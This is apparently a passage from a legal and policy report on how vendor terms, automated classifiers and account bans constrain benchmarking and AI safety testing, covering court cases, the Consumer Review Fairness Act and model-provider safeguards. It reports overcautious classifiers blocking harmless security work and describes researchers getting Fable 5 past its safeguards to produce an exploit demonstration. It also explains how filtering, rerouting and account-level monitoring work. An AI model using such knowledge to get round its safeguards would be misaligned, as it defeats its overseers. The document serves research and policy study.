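In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls. It appears to have asked Network Associates for permission to include the company's Gauntlet firewall, and to have published the review after the company refused. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting the notice. According to the state's lawsuit, as described in *State Standing Up for Users* (Dyck, 2002), the company demanded a "correction/retraction".

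New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and then sued. The company replied that it had never enforced the restriction and had stopped using it, but the state produced a license printed in September 2001 with a similar restriction. In January 2003 a New York trial court ruled for the state on narrow grounds in *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*. The notice called its restrictions "rules and regulations" and told customers to read the license agreement as well. The agreement didn't contain the restrictions and stated that it was the complete contract, so customers could conclude that some outside law banned unauthorized reviews. The court found that this could deceive people, which was enough under New York's consumer-protection law, without proof that the notice had actually misled anyone.

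The court barred the company from selling software with that notice. It also ordered the company to tell the attorney general at least 30 days before including any other language that restricted the publication of tests. Spitzer had asked for a penalty of 50 cents for each copy sold with the notice, but the court postponed that decision until the company reported how many such copies it had sold.

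Spitzer said the court had "struck down this highly restrictive clause", according to CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban*. The court did strike down this particular notice, but it didn't hold that benchmark bans are unlawful in general, and its order to give notice of future restrictions suggests that some might be allowed. The court called the language unenforceable but didn't explain why, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out. A vendor that puts a plainly worded ban in the license itself avoids the deception the court objected to, though the ban might still fail for other reasons under general contract law.

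### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress went further in 2016 with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which applies to form contracts, the standardized contracts that customers have no meaningful chance to negotiate. The Act voids terms that stop an individual customer from publishing a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of what they bought, and it makes offering a contract with such a term unlawful. "Performance assessment" describes a benchmark well, so a researcher who pays for a chatbot subscription in their own name would have a strong argument that a benchmark ban in the standard terms was void.

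The argument is weaker for most professional testing. The Act protects an "individual" who is a party to the contract, but the customer for cloud or API access is often a university or a company. The Act also covers only form contracts used in "selling or leasing" goods or services, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't apply to a free download. It doesn't cover negotiated evaluation agreements, because they aren't form contracts.

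The Act also lets vendors protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company with an unreleased product might argue that its contract makes test results confidential. That argument seems weak when the tester produced the results, because the exception covers information obtained from someone else.

The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the Act, so a researcher can't sue under it. But if a vendor sued a researcher for publishing, the researcher could argue that the ban was void. The Act protects only publication, so a researcher who jailbroke a chatbot to get the result would still have broken the rule against jailbreaking.

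### Vendors that backed down

Publicity and competition have removed some of these clauses without a court ruling. In August 2018 Intel released an update to its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip, to address a security flaw called Foreshadow. The license forbade users to "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results". Many people wanted those results because full protection could require switching off hyper-threading, a feature that lets one processor core handle two streams of work. The software company Red Hat had measured performance changes ranging from a 30 percent gain to a 50 percent loss, with most tests showing losses of up to 30 percent. The Register's *Intel rips up microcode security fix license that banned benchmarking* (2018) reports that Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, withheld the update because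 of the license.

Intel removed the ban two days after The Register reported Debian's decision. The Register attributed the clause to a wish to hide the slowdown, but bit-tech's *Intel backtracks on benchmark-banning microcode licence* (2018) notes that Intel didn't explain why it had added the clause. Bruce Perens, an open-source pioneer who had criticized the license, thought its writer hadn't considered where the microcode would go. If he was right, a company can end up with a benchmark ban that nobody decided it needed.

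On November 8, 2021, Databricks dropped its ban, partly out of self-interest. It had just set an official record on TPC-DS, a standard database benchmark, and had published an unflattering result for Snowflake. Its new terms included a "DeWitt Embrace Clause", under which a competitor's own ban no longer applies to Databricks if that competitor benchmarks Databricks.

Snowflake replaced its ban two days later with the rule requiring full methods. It also disputed Databricks' figures and said anyone could repeat its own test for about $300. Buyers learned more from this argument than they would have if the two companies had forbidden each other to publish. Other database companies have since dropped their bans, including PlanetScale and SingleStore, which announced the change in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. Luu says Oracle still has its ban.

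Snowflake has since become a little stricter. By May 2024, its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) required customers to show Snowflake their results "reasonably in advance" of publication. Snowflake can't veto publication, and many security researchers give vendors advance notice anyway. But the policy doesn't define "reasonably", which could matter to a researcher with a conference deadline.

### Where the clause appears in AI

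AI developers have a commercial reason to tolerate benchmarks, since they use the results to advertise new models. Restrictions on publishing benchmark results come mostly from companies that host other developers' models or supply software used with them.

| Terms | What they cover | Publishing test results |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2026 | Google's cloud services, including hosted AI models | Allowed with full methods and a right for Google to test back |
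| Databricks, terms for Google models, as posted in November 2025 | Google's models used through Databricks | Banned |
| Snowflake, February 2025 | Its data service and AI features | Allowed with full methods and advance notice; previews need written approval |
| NVIDIA, evaluation license, February 2025 | Unreleased software and AI models | Needs prior written consent |
| NVIDIA, NMX-M license | Networking software | Banned for benchmarking and performance data |
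| NVIDIA, TensorRT Cloud terms | A cloud service for making models run faster | Needs written approval for security tests |

The Databricks entry is odd because the company has campaigned against such clauses. Customers may benchmark Google's models but "may not publicly disclose the results", so a researcher could publish a Gemini score obtained through Google Cloud but not the same score obtained through Databricks. The wording probably came from Google, because the next sentence of the terms bars tests on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider", a phrase that Google Cloud also uses.

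It's unclear whether the ban is still in force. Databricks' *Applicable model terms*, as posted in November 2026, lists Google's newer Gemini 4 models among those with separate terms, and those terms may have changed. A tester who uses Databricks would need to check the current terms before starting.

NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, has the broadest restriction in the table. Its evaluation license classes benchmark results as confidential and covers "any evaluation or test results" about the software and models supplied under it, and about any models the user derives from them. The license lasts six months from the first download, but the confidentiality duty continues after it expires.

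NVIDIA applies this license only to unreleased products, where secrecy is easier to defend. A fault in an early version may be gone by the time the product ships, so a published score could mislead buyers. But a safety finding can also do the most good before release, when the company can still fix or delay the product. Google's terms for its own unreleased cloud products add no further ban on publishing, so a company can offer a preview without one.

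For now, these clauses do little to limit safety research on the best-known chatbots, because researchers can usually access the same models through a service that doesn't ban publishing results. The clauses matter more when a product is available only from the company that restricts publication, as with an early NVIDIA model. Customers who want to report on the model they use may also have to give up their existing host and run the test elsewhere.

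### When a safety result counts as a benchmark

Google Cloud and Snowflake permit or restrict "benchmark tests" without defining the term. In the AI field, a benchmark ordinarily means a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. If the university team reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 4 percent of ten thousand conversations, that is a benchmark result, even though it measures safety rather than speed or skill. A single transcript of a chatbot encouraging self-harm probably isn't one, because it has no score and makes no comparison. A red team's description of several ways past a filter, with no failure rate, probably isn't one either.

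Other contracts use broader words. AWS's clause covers "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations", which would include a ranking of five chatbots by how they answer a suicidal user. NVIDIA's evaluation license covers any test result, so publishing even a single transcript would require consent. The NMX-M license refers to "performance data", which most naturally means speed and reliability in networking software.

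If a contract's publication restriction refers only to benchmarks, a more careful study is more likely to fall under it. Researchers fix their prompts in advance, count the failures and compare several companies so that readers can judge how serious a problem is, but these steps also make the work look more like a benchmark. Someone who posts three alarming screenshots is less likely to violate the clause, though their evidence is much weaker.

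The requirement to publish full methods causes a different problem. It works well for databases because publishing a query hurts nobody, but a safety test may contain working jailbreaks or detailed questions about weapons. A responsible researcher may withhold these until the company has fixed the flaw, or permanently. Google Cloud requires the public disclosure itself to include "all necessary information to replicate the Tests", and Snowflake has a similar rule. Neither benchmarking clause makes an exception for dangerous material. Read literally, they don't let a researcher publish the failure rate and send the prompts privately to the company. The obvious fix would be to allow this.

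Permission to publish a benchmark doesn't override a provider's other rules. Snowflake's permission is "subject to the use restrictions herein", which include a ban on evading the content filters in its AI features. A customer may therefore publish how often the AI refuses a plainly worded harmful request, but measuring how often a jailbreak gets past the refusal would breach the policy. Databricks' terms for Google models similarly forbid "using prompts to discover training data", so testing whether a model leaks personal information from its training data would breach the terms even if the results were never published.

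## Account suspensions and automated blocking

A company can enforce its terms against someone testing a hosted model without going to court, by blocking the prompt, sending it to a weaker model or closing the account. Most of this enforcement is automated, and it often happens before the tester has seen an answer.

### From a prompt to a ban

The process usually starts with a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that looks for a particular kind of harmful request or answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that several can run at once during a conversation. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they look for hacking techniques, a large share of biology questions, attempts to copy the model, and some work on building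 advanced AI models. They also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A researcher who uploads a collection of hacking prompts for Fable to sort could trigger a block without attacking anything.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the request usually goes to a weaker model, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry or Opus 4.8 for hacking. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned this feature off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic can also stop Claude from answering, or steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model. OpenAI runs an additional automated check on some hacking and biology requests and may withhold the answer afterwards. A notice about this check doesn't by itself mean that the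 user broke a rule, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

Companies may screen an account more strictly after it repeatedly triggers their safety filters. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes applying more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and removing those filters after a period of few or no violations. For its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from an account that has recently sent many that looked risky, regardless of the new requests' topics. Activity in Codex, its coding tool, can trigger these checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

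Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic's software summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes each account's summaries together for signs of misuse. The company uses both automated systems and human reviewers, but its 2025 post doesn't specify which decisions require human review.

OpenAI's grounds for warning a user include attempts to bypass safeguards, harmful content and "abnormal usage" of the API. If the violations continue, OpenAI may restrict the account further or close it permanently. Anthropic warns API customers based on thresholds that cover their entire API account. Both companies now let banned users request a review. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at Anthropic.

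Either company may also ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes requests for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which may appear when a user opens certain features or during routine checks. Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges. OpenAI may disable an account if its owner doesn't complete a required check. Researchers who don't want a company to know they are testing its product may therefore be unable to stay anonymous.

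### Why testers get caught, and what they lose

The university team in the self-harm study would ask a chatbot ten thousand alarming questions in a few weeks, while an ordinary user might ask one in a year. Many of the team's questions would be rewordings of the same request, so in the company's records the team would look much like an attacker trying different wordings until one works.

Researchers who never write a harmful prompt can also have requests blocked, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

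A ban can affect people who had nothing to do with the test. If activity that looks like hacking passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off API access to the models concerned. It may do this to the whole organization if the customer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. If a university's departments share one API account, a red team in one department could thus interrupt a project on hospital records in another. Separate identifiers reduce that risk, but under the rules for GPT-5, OpenAI can block an identifier and "cannot currently unblock" it individually. Repeated violations can still lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organization. Anthropic also puts whole organizations on hold for unusual activity, though a member can ask for a review.

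Longpre and colleagues found that repeated suspensions without refunds cost researchers hundreds of dollars, and that opening a new account was difficult because companies also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Banned Claude users can still log in to export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation, so a safety researcher could be unable to export the conversations needed as evidence.

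As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for Fable requests that its biology, copying and AI-development classifiers blocked before any answer appeared. The company said it did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Researchers studying how often those classifiers block requests would pay the same charge.

### Midjourney's bans

The best-documented suspensions involve Midjourney, a company whose software makes images from written descriptions. In December 2023 the artist Reid Southen publicized tests in which the software produced apparent copies of copyrighted work. Midjourney promptly banned him and wiped his account, according to DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked with Southen, wrote that this happened the same day.

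*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published by IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, shows recognizable actors and characters from films, games and television that Marcus and Southen got Midjourney to create. They wrote that the company had banned them three times "for investigating the nature of their training materials". Longpre and colleagues add that the suspensions came without warnings or reasons. Southen co-wrote that paper, so the two accounts aren't independent.

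Midjourney also changed its terms to tell users not to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property, and threatened legal action or a permanent ban. The terms already included, or soon would, a blunter passage about users who knowingly infringe and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues regard the change as a penalty for research like Southen's. The wording doesn't mention research, and a company has an ordinary interest in making infringers pay. But the word "try" is a problem for testers, because testing whether a model will copy a film character requires trying to make it do so.

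Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher, also lost his Midjourney account after publicizing a flaw. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that the software produced nude images from the prompt "beach party", although Midjourney's rules banned such content. Since that prompt looks innocent, the publicity seems a more likely reason for the ban than the test. Boucher himself wrote that The Debrief's reporting was "presumably" the cause, so the company evidently had not given him a reason.

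Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Inflection during public-interest research. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the researchers did or whether the companies had good grounds. Their paper calls Midjourney the most prolific of the four companies at suspending researchers and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Longpre (2024) said in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers had lost accounts "in many companies and cases", but gave no count.

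### Fable 5 and the security researchers

The most prominent complaints of 2026 concern blocked requests rather than closed accounts. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 as a restricted public version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. By the next day, security researchers were complaining that its safeguards interfered with harmless work. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said Fable 5 refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Another researcher said that asking for a code review was enough to trigger the safeguards. Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, found that a request for secure code sent him to a weaker model, but he thought it sensible to start with strict limits and relax them later.

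On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals from using it. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until July 1, which stopped any outside tests then under way.

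Security leaders defended the model in an open letter. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they called the strict guardrails a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day" and argued that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable do. Anthropic's own tests supported this argument, as every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

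Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Amazon's finding made the product stricter for every later tester, including those whose work had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI relax some limits for security professionals they approve.

### What a blocked test measures

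Filters also affect what a test result means. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot. A filter stops 900 of them, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 80 of the 100 that get through. The tester sees a failure rate of 8 percent and may conclude that the model is fairly safe, although it failed on 80 percent of the requests that reached it.

The 8 percent figure is still right for how the product behaves today, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the company loosened the filter, or to how the model would behave in another product with different filters. Filters can also make a model look too cautious. A launch-day study of whether Fable 5 was too cautious might have measured little besides its classifiers.

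Longpre and colleagues list three reasons a closed system may give no answer: a filter caught the prompt, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the reply. These are hard to tell apart from outside, and each needs a different fix, so reporting only that "the chatbot refused" may not help the developer or the public much.

Anthropic now labels some of these events. In the Claude app, a notice shows when another model has taken over. A tester who ignores it could count Opus's answer, and every later answer in the same conversation, as Fable's. Through the API, a blocked Fable request returns the code that normally means success, plus a "stop reason". A script that checks only for errors would miss the block and might record an empty answer as a refusal by the model.

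Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with invisible safeguards on some requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers objected, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and that the company apologized and made the safeguards visible. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. Invisible ones, it said, could be aimed more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. The company called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden safeguards were worse for testers than an outright block, because testers could not tell whether a poor answer came from a safeguard or from the model's lack of ability.

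An account's history can also distort the results. If the first few hundred prompts trigger stricter filters, later prompts face a different system, and the model may seem to grow safer during the study. Another team with a new account could get different figures from the same prompts. Results can also depend on where a tester buys access. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a time different services could block different requests to the same model. A careful study would record the date, the service, the model that answered and any reason given for a block, and would count blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals.

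### The case for strict enforcement

Companies face a lot of real misuse. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a surveillance tool. The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The distillation campaign that Anthropic reported used 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows why a company can't wait for conspicuous misuse by a single account before it acts.

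There is also a reasonable argument for blocking some harmless requests. Most jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past a classifier. If the classifier also blocks harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, these jailbreaks reach only harmless material. Anthropic regards Amazon's bypass as an example of this. In biology, Anthropic accepted that blocking would hinder legitimate users because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The argument is weaker for abilities that other public models already have, since an attacker can use one of those models instead.

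These reasons support blocking dangerous answers more strongly than they support banning the people who ask for them. A block prevents the harm immediately, whoever the user is. It is worth also banning someone who keeps attacking the model, but a ban harms an honest researcher far more than losing one answer does.

Anthropic's appeal figures don't show how often it bans users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. In the first half of 2025, it reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals, or one for every 35 appeals. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The bans also cover very different conduct, including opening an account from an unsupported country, and the totals don't show how many of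 the users were researchers. Even a red-teamer who appealed might not have the ban counted as a mistake, because a reviewer who asks only whether the user broke the rules would uphold a ban for jailbreaking Claude to test it.

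## Whether the terms would hold up as contracts

A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. To win money or a court order, it would have to prove that the two had a valid agreement, that the researcher broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. Even then, federal law or public policy might override the term the researcher broke. Claims under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law follow separate rules.

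Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies' terms are much weaker in court than they look. But their argument is less effective against some clauses, including the bans that safety testers are most likely to breach.

### Whether the researcher agreed

Most American courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice through a conspicuous link. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforces terms that a user clicks to accept, but not terms that are only posted on the site. A sign-in page saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms falls in between. Henderson and Lemley put ChatGPT in this middle group, while Anthropic required users to accept its terms when creating an account.

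Bad page design can still keep a website's terms from binding its users. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the lending platform LendingTree couldn't force a dispute into arbitration, because the design of its websites had prevented "mutual assent" to their terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. But an AI company could fix such a problem with a checkbox, so this defense is unreliable for a researcher with an account.

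Terms are harder to enforce against people without accounts. In January 2024 a federal judge rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, which collects and sells web data, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could copy the public posts without logging in. Similarly, people often re-upload open-weight models with the license missing or changed, and a researcher who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to anything.

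A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If the university team in the self-harm study publishes its transcripts, someone who never accepted the chatbot developer's terms can analyze the transcripts without breaching the contract.

### Breach and loss

Breach would often be easy to prove, because the company has a record of the prompts. Vague wording doesn't necessarily protect the researcher. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, banned "scraping" without defining it. In X's case against a nonprofit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used the word's general meaning, which is extracting data from a website into a structured format. A court could likewise try to find an ordinary meaning for "unsolicited safety testing", which OpenAI bans.

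The company would find it harder to prove a loss. If a researcher pays for an account, gets a dangerous answer and tells nobody, the company has lost almost nothing. Its larger losses come when the researcher publishes and customers leave.

X tried to recover this kind of loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit in the scraping case. CCDH had collected posts from X and published reports criticizing what the platform allowed. X sued in 2023, claiming among other things that CCDH had broken X's terms of service. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that X wanted "to have it both ways" by seeking damages for harm to its reputation without pleading defamation. A defamation claim would have required X to show that the reports were false.

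Breyer also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits aimed at speech. He concluded that X had sued to punish CCDH for its criticism "and perhaps in order to dissuade others", as MediaPost reports in *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*.

X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned the scraping and not the reports. The distinction is reasonable, since a good purpose doesn't by itself excuse a breach of contract. But X must then show what losses the scraping caused, apart from those caused by the bad publicity. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) that companies shouldn't be able to recover reputational damages through a contract claim, and that terms which chill speech in the public interest are void.

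The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

Another judge on the same trial court, William Alsup, took a similar view of damages in X's separate case against Bright Data. In May 2024 he held that under California law a breach of contract "without damage is not actionable", as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports. X hadn't alleged any damage from Bright Data's access. These rulings are especially relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where this court sits.

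If the appeal court agrees with Breyer, a developer would struggle to recover damages for sales it lost because parents read the self-harm study. It could still claim any costs it could prove from dealing with the test itself, or ask a court to order the researcher to stop.

### Whether there is anything to license

A software license usually relies heavily on copyright. The developer owns the program and lets people copy it on certain conditions. Someone who copies it without meeting those conditions may be infringing copyright, so the developer doesn't have to rely on contract law. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the license.

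Henderson and Lemley think AI companies mostly lack this protection. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office said in 2023 that typing a prompt is like giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The machine determines how the instructions are carried out, so the result generally has no human author. If anyone has a claim to the output, it is more likely the user than the developer.

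Copyright may not protect model weights either. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a "process, system, method of operation". One counterargument is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley reply that a person wrote the source code that was compiled, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

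A developer might instead claim the weights as a copyrighted compilation of its training data. But it usually doesn't own that data, and gathering whatever is available on the internet involves little of the creativity that copyright requires. The developer probably owns the program that runs the model, but users can often replace that program with another.

If model weights aren't copyrightable, the penalty in many open-weight licenses is much weaker than it looks. Meta can end the Llama license of a researcher who removes the model's safeguards, but the researcher may not need a license to keep using the weights. Meta would then have to rely on a contract claim, which works only against someone who agreed to its terms. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had settled whether weights are copyrightable, so a researcher who relied on this argument would be taking a risk.

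### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the US is mostly state law, which federal copyright law can override, or *preempt*. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights equivalent to those it grants, such as the right to control copying. It can do so even when the material isn't copyrightable, because Congress meant to leave some things free for anyone to use. Otherwise a company could use a contract to control facts or ideas that it can't own under copyright law.

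Courts disagree about when copyright law displaces a contract claim. Most ask whether the state-law claim includes an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In 1996, the Seventh Circuit decided in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that the agreement itself was enough to make it different. Many courts have followed that reasoning, under which copyright law almost never displaces a contract.

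The Second Circuit, which includes New York, is more willing to reject contract claims. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms instead of infringement. The court held in 2022 that copyright law barred the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

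In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd.*, Judge Alsup instead asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called *conflict preemption*. He wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system" by enforcing them. X's users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a non-exclusive license to display them. Enforcing the terms would have let X exclude others from work it didn't own, prevented uses that copyright law permits as *fair use*, and restricted access to material that can't be copyrighted, such as usernames and likes.

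He limited this reasoning to mass standard terms and said he wasn't addressing contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. An invited evaluator who negotiates an agreement with a developer would therefore have more trouble relying on this reasoning than an ordinary account holder would.

In November 2024 Alsup let X revive part of its case. X's original claim that scraping had harmed its computers had failed because the allegations were too thin, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The amended claim alleged server failures and slow service. It was for interference with property, not breach of contract, and a few thousand ordinary prompts seem unlikely to cause comparable harm.

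The law professor Guy Rub welcomed Alsup's approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He also noted that it avoided many Ninth Circuit decisions refusing to let copyright law expressly displace contract claims. The law firm Skadden (2024) said the ruling was arguably a significant departure from years of case law. A researcher can cite the ruling but can't depend on it, because one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges.

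### Which clauses are weakest

Bans on training competing models are the easiest to challenge. A developer that enforced one would be using a contract to control text it doesn't own, much as Genius did. Henderson and Lemley add that contracts requiring customers not to compete raise antitrust concerns, and that California generally voids noncompete agreements. Companies would also look hypocritical enforcing such a ban, since they defend their own scraping as fair use. If the university team were sued for training its self-harm grader on Claude's answers, it would have several arguments against the claim.

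Bans on reverse engineering are less certain. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, but courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid it.

Rules against harmful uses have a better chance of holding up in court. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing people who used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. OpenAI's complaint would be about deception, not copying, so a court could treat the claim as different from copyright. Judges would also have good policy reasons to enforce such a rule. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific rules to do better than vague ones, but they warn that Alsup's approach could threaten even the narrow ones.

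Midjourney's threat to collect money from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property would have been harder to enforce because it was closely tied to copyright. The company removed the passage after researchers complained that it discouraged their work.

A ban on jailbreaking seems even less like a copyright claim than a ban on disinformation, because the developer would be objecting to how someone used its service, whether or not they copied the answer. Copyright preemption would help a red-teamer much less than it would help a company that trains a rival model. The red-teamer would do better to argue that the developer had suffered no recoverable loss, or that enforcing the ban against good-faith research would be against public policy. If the developer sued over publication, the Consumer Review Fairness Act might also void the relevant clause.

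### The case for enforcing the terms anyway

A contract doesn't need copyright behind it, because people can make binding promises about things neither of them owns. *ProCD* gives a developer strong support for enforcing those promises. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, has also tried to enforce an open-source license purely as a contract. It sued the television maker Vizio for source code, without asking for damages or any copyright remedy. Vizio argued unsuccessfully that copyright law preempted the claim and that the case belonged in federal court. The case was awaiting trial in a California state court when the lawyer Heather Meeker discussed it in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024). So the lack of copyright in model weights wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim against someone who had clicked to accept the license.

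Account access is also valuable in itself. Running a large model costs money, and a company can offer the service on condition that customers don't attack it. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may refuse access, but deny that this entitles it to impose whatever conditions it likes. They are right about conditions that stifle competition, but a rule against bypassing the service's safeguards is much more closely connected to what the company sells.

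This objection is strongest for hosted models. Bright Data collected posts that X had already made public, while a person testing Claude logs in and uses Anthropic's computers to generate new answers. The objection is weaker for downloaded models because the researcher supplies the computer and the developer has no ongoing service to protect.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that some terms may bind users who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Their argument gives researchers a serious defense, but ignoring the terms is still risky.

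### Why developers have avoided court

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its AI terms, though that may have changed by late 2026. Developers had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices to websites hosting unauthorized copies of its first Llama model. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

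Legal risk explains this restraint better than cost does, since these are some of the richest companies in the world. They could lose in court, and winning could also hurt them, because AI companies train on material from websites whose terms increasingly forbid it. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its ban on training with ChatGPT's answers, a newspaper could cite the decision against OpenAI.

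Henderson and Lemley recommend that developers rely more on technical safeguards and that lawmakers ban harmful uses directly. They would let courts enforce some narrow rules against harmful use, but not restrictions on competition. They warn lawmakers against relying on private licenses. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees keep a tool that labels AI-generated content, but that requirement may achieve little if courts won't enforce the license.

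Legislation at least goes through a public process, whereas a company can rewrite its terms by itself. But the First Amendment prevents US governments from banning some hateful or false speech that a company might forbid by contract. A badly drafted law could also be worse for safety testers than the terms it replaced, because a researcher who generated banned material could be prosecuted instead of losing an account.

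### Why a weak claim can still deter

CCDH won in the trial court in March 2024 and was still defending the ruling in the Ninth Circuit two and a half years later. X and its foreign subsidiaries also sued the watchdog Media Matters in three jurisdictions over an article about pro-Nazi posts appearing beside major brands' advertisements. Media Matters asked a US court to block the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had asked too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Media Matters Acted Too Late in Moving in U.S. Court to Block*, 2025). A small research group could run out of money long before a court decided whether copyright law displaced the contract.

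Anti-SLAPP laws should reduce this pressure by ending weak cases early. But in October 2025 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the protection that California's law gives defendants in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* (2025) notes that California's state courts now offer much stronger protection than federal courts, which makes the choice of court more important. The company bringing the suit usually chooses first. The law firm O'Melveny warned that the decision could push defendants to settle meritless cases to avoid the time and expense of litigation.

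An *arbitration clause* sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This can be cheaper, but the losing side has little opportunity to appeal, and the decision doesn't create a precedent that other researchers can use. An *indemnity* makes one side cover certain losses or legal costs that the other side incurs. A researcher who accepted a broad indemnity might have to pay if, for example, someone whose personal information appeared in a published transcript sued the developer. What an indemnity covers depends heavily on its exact wording, and it may remain in force even if a law voids another clause.

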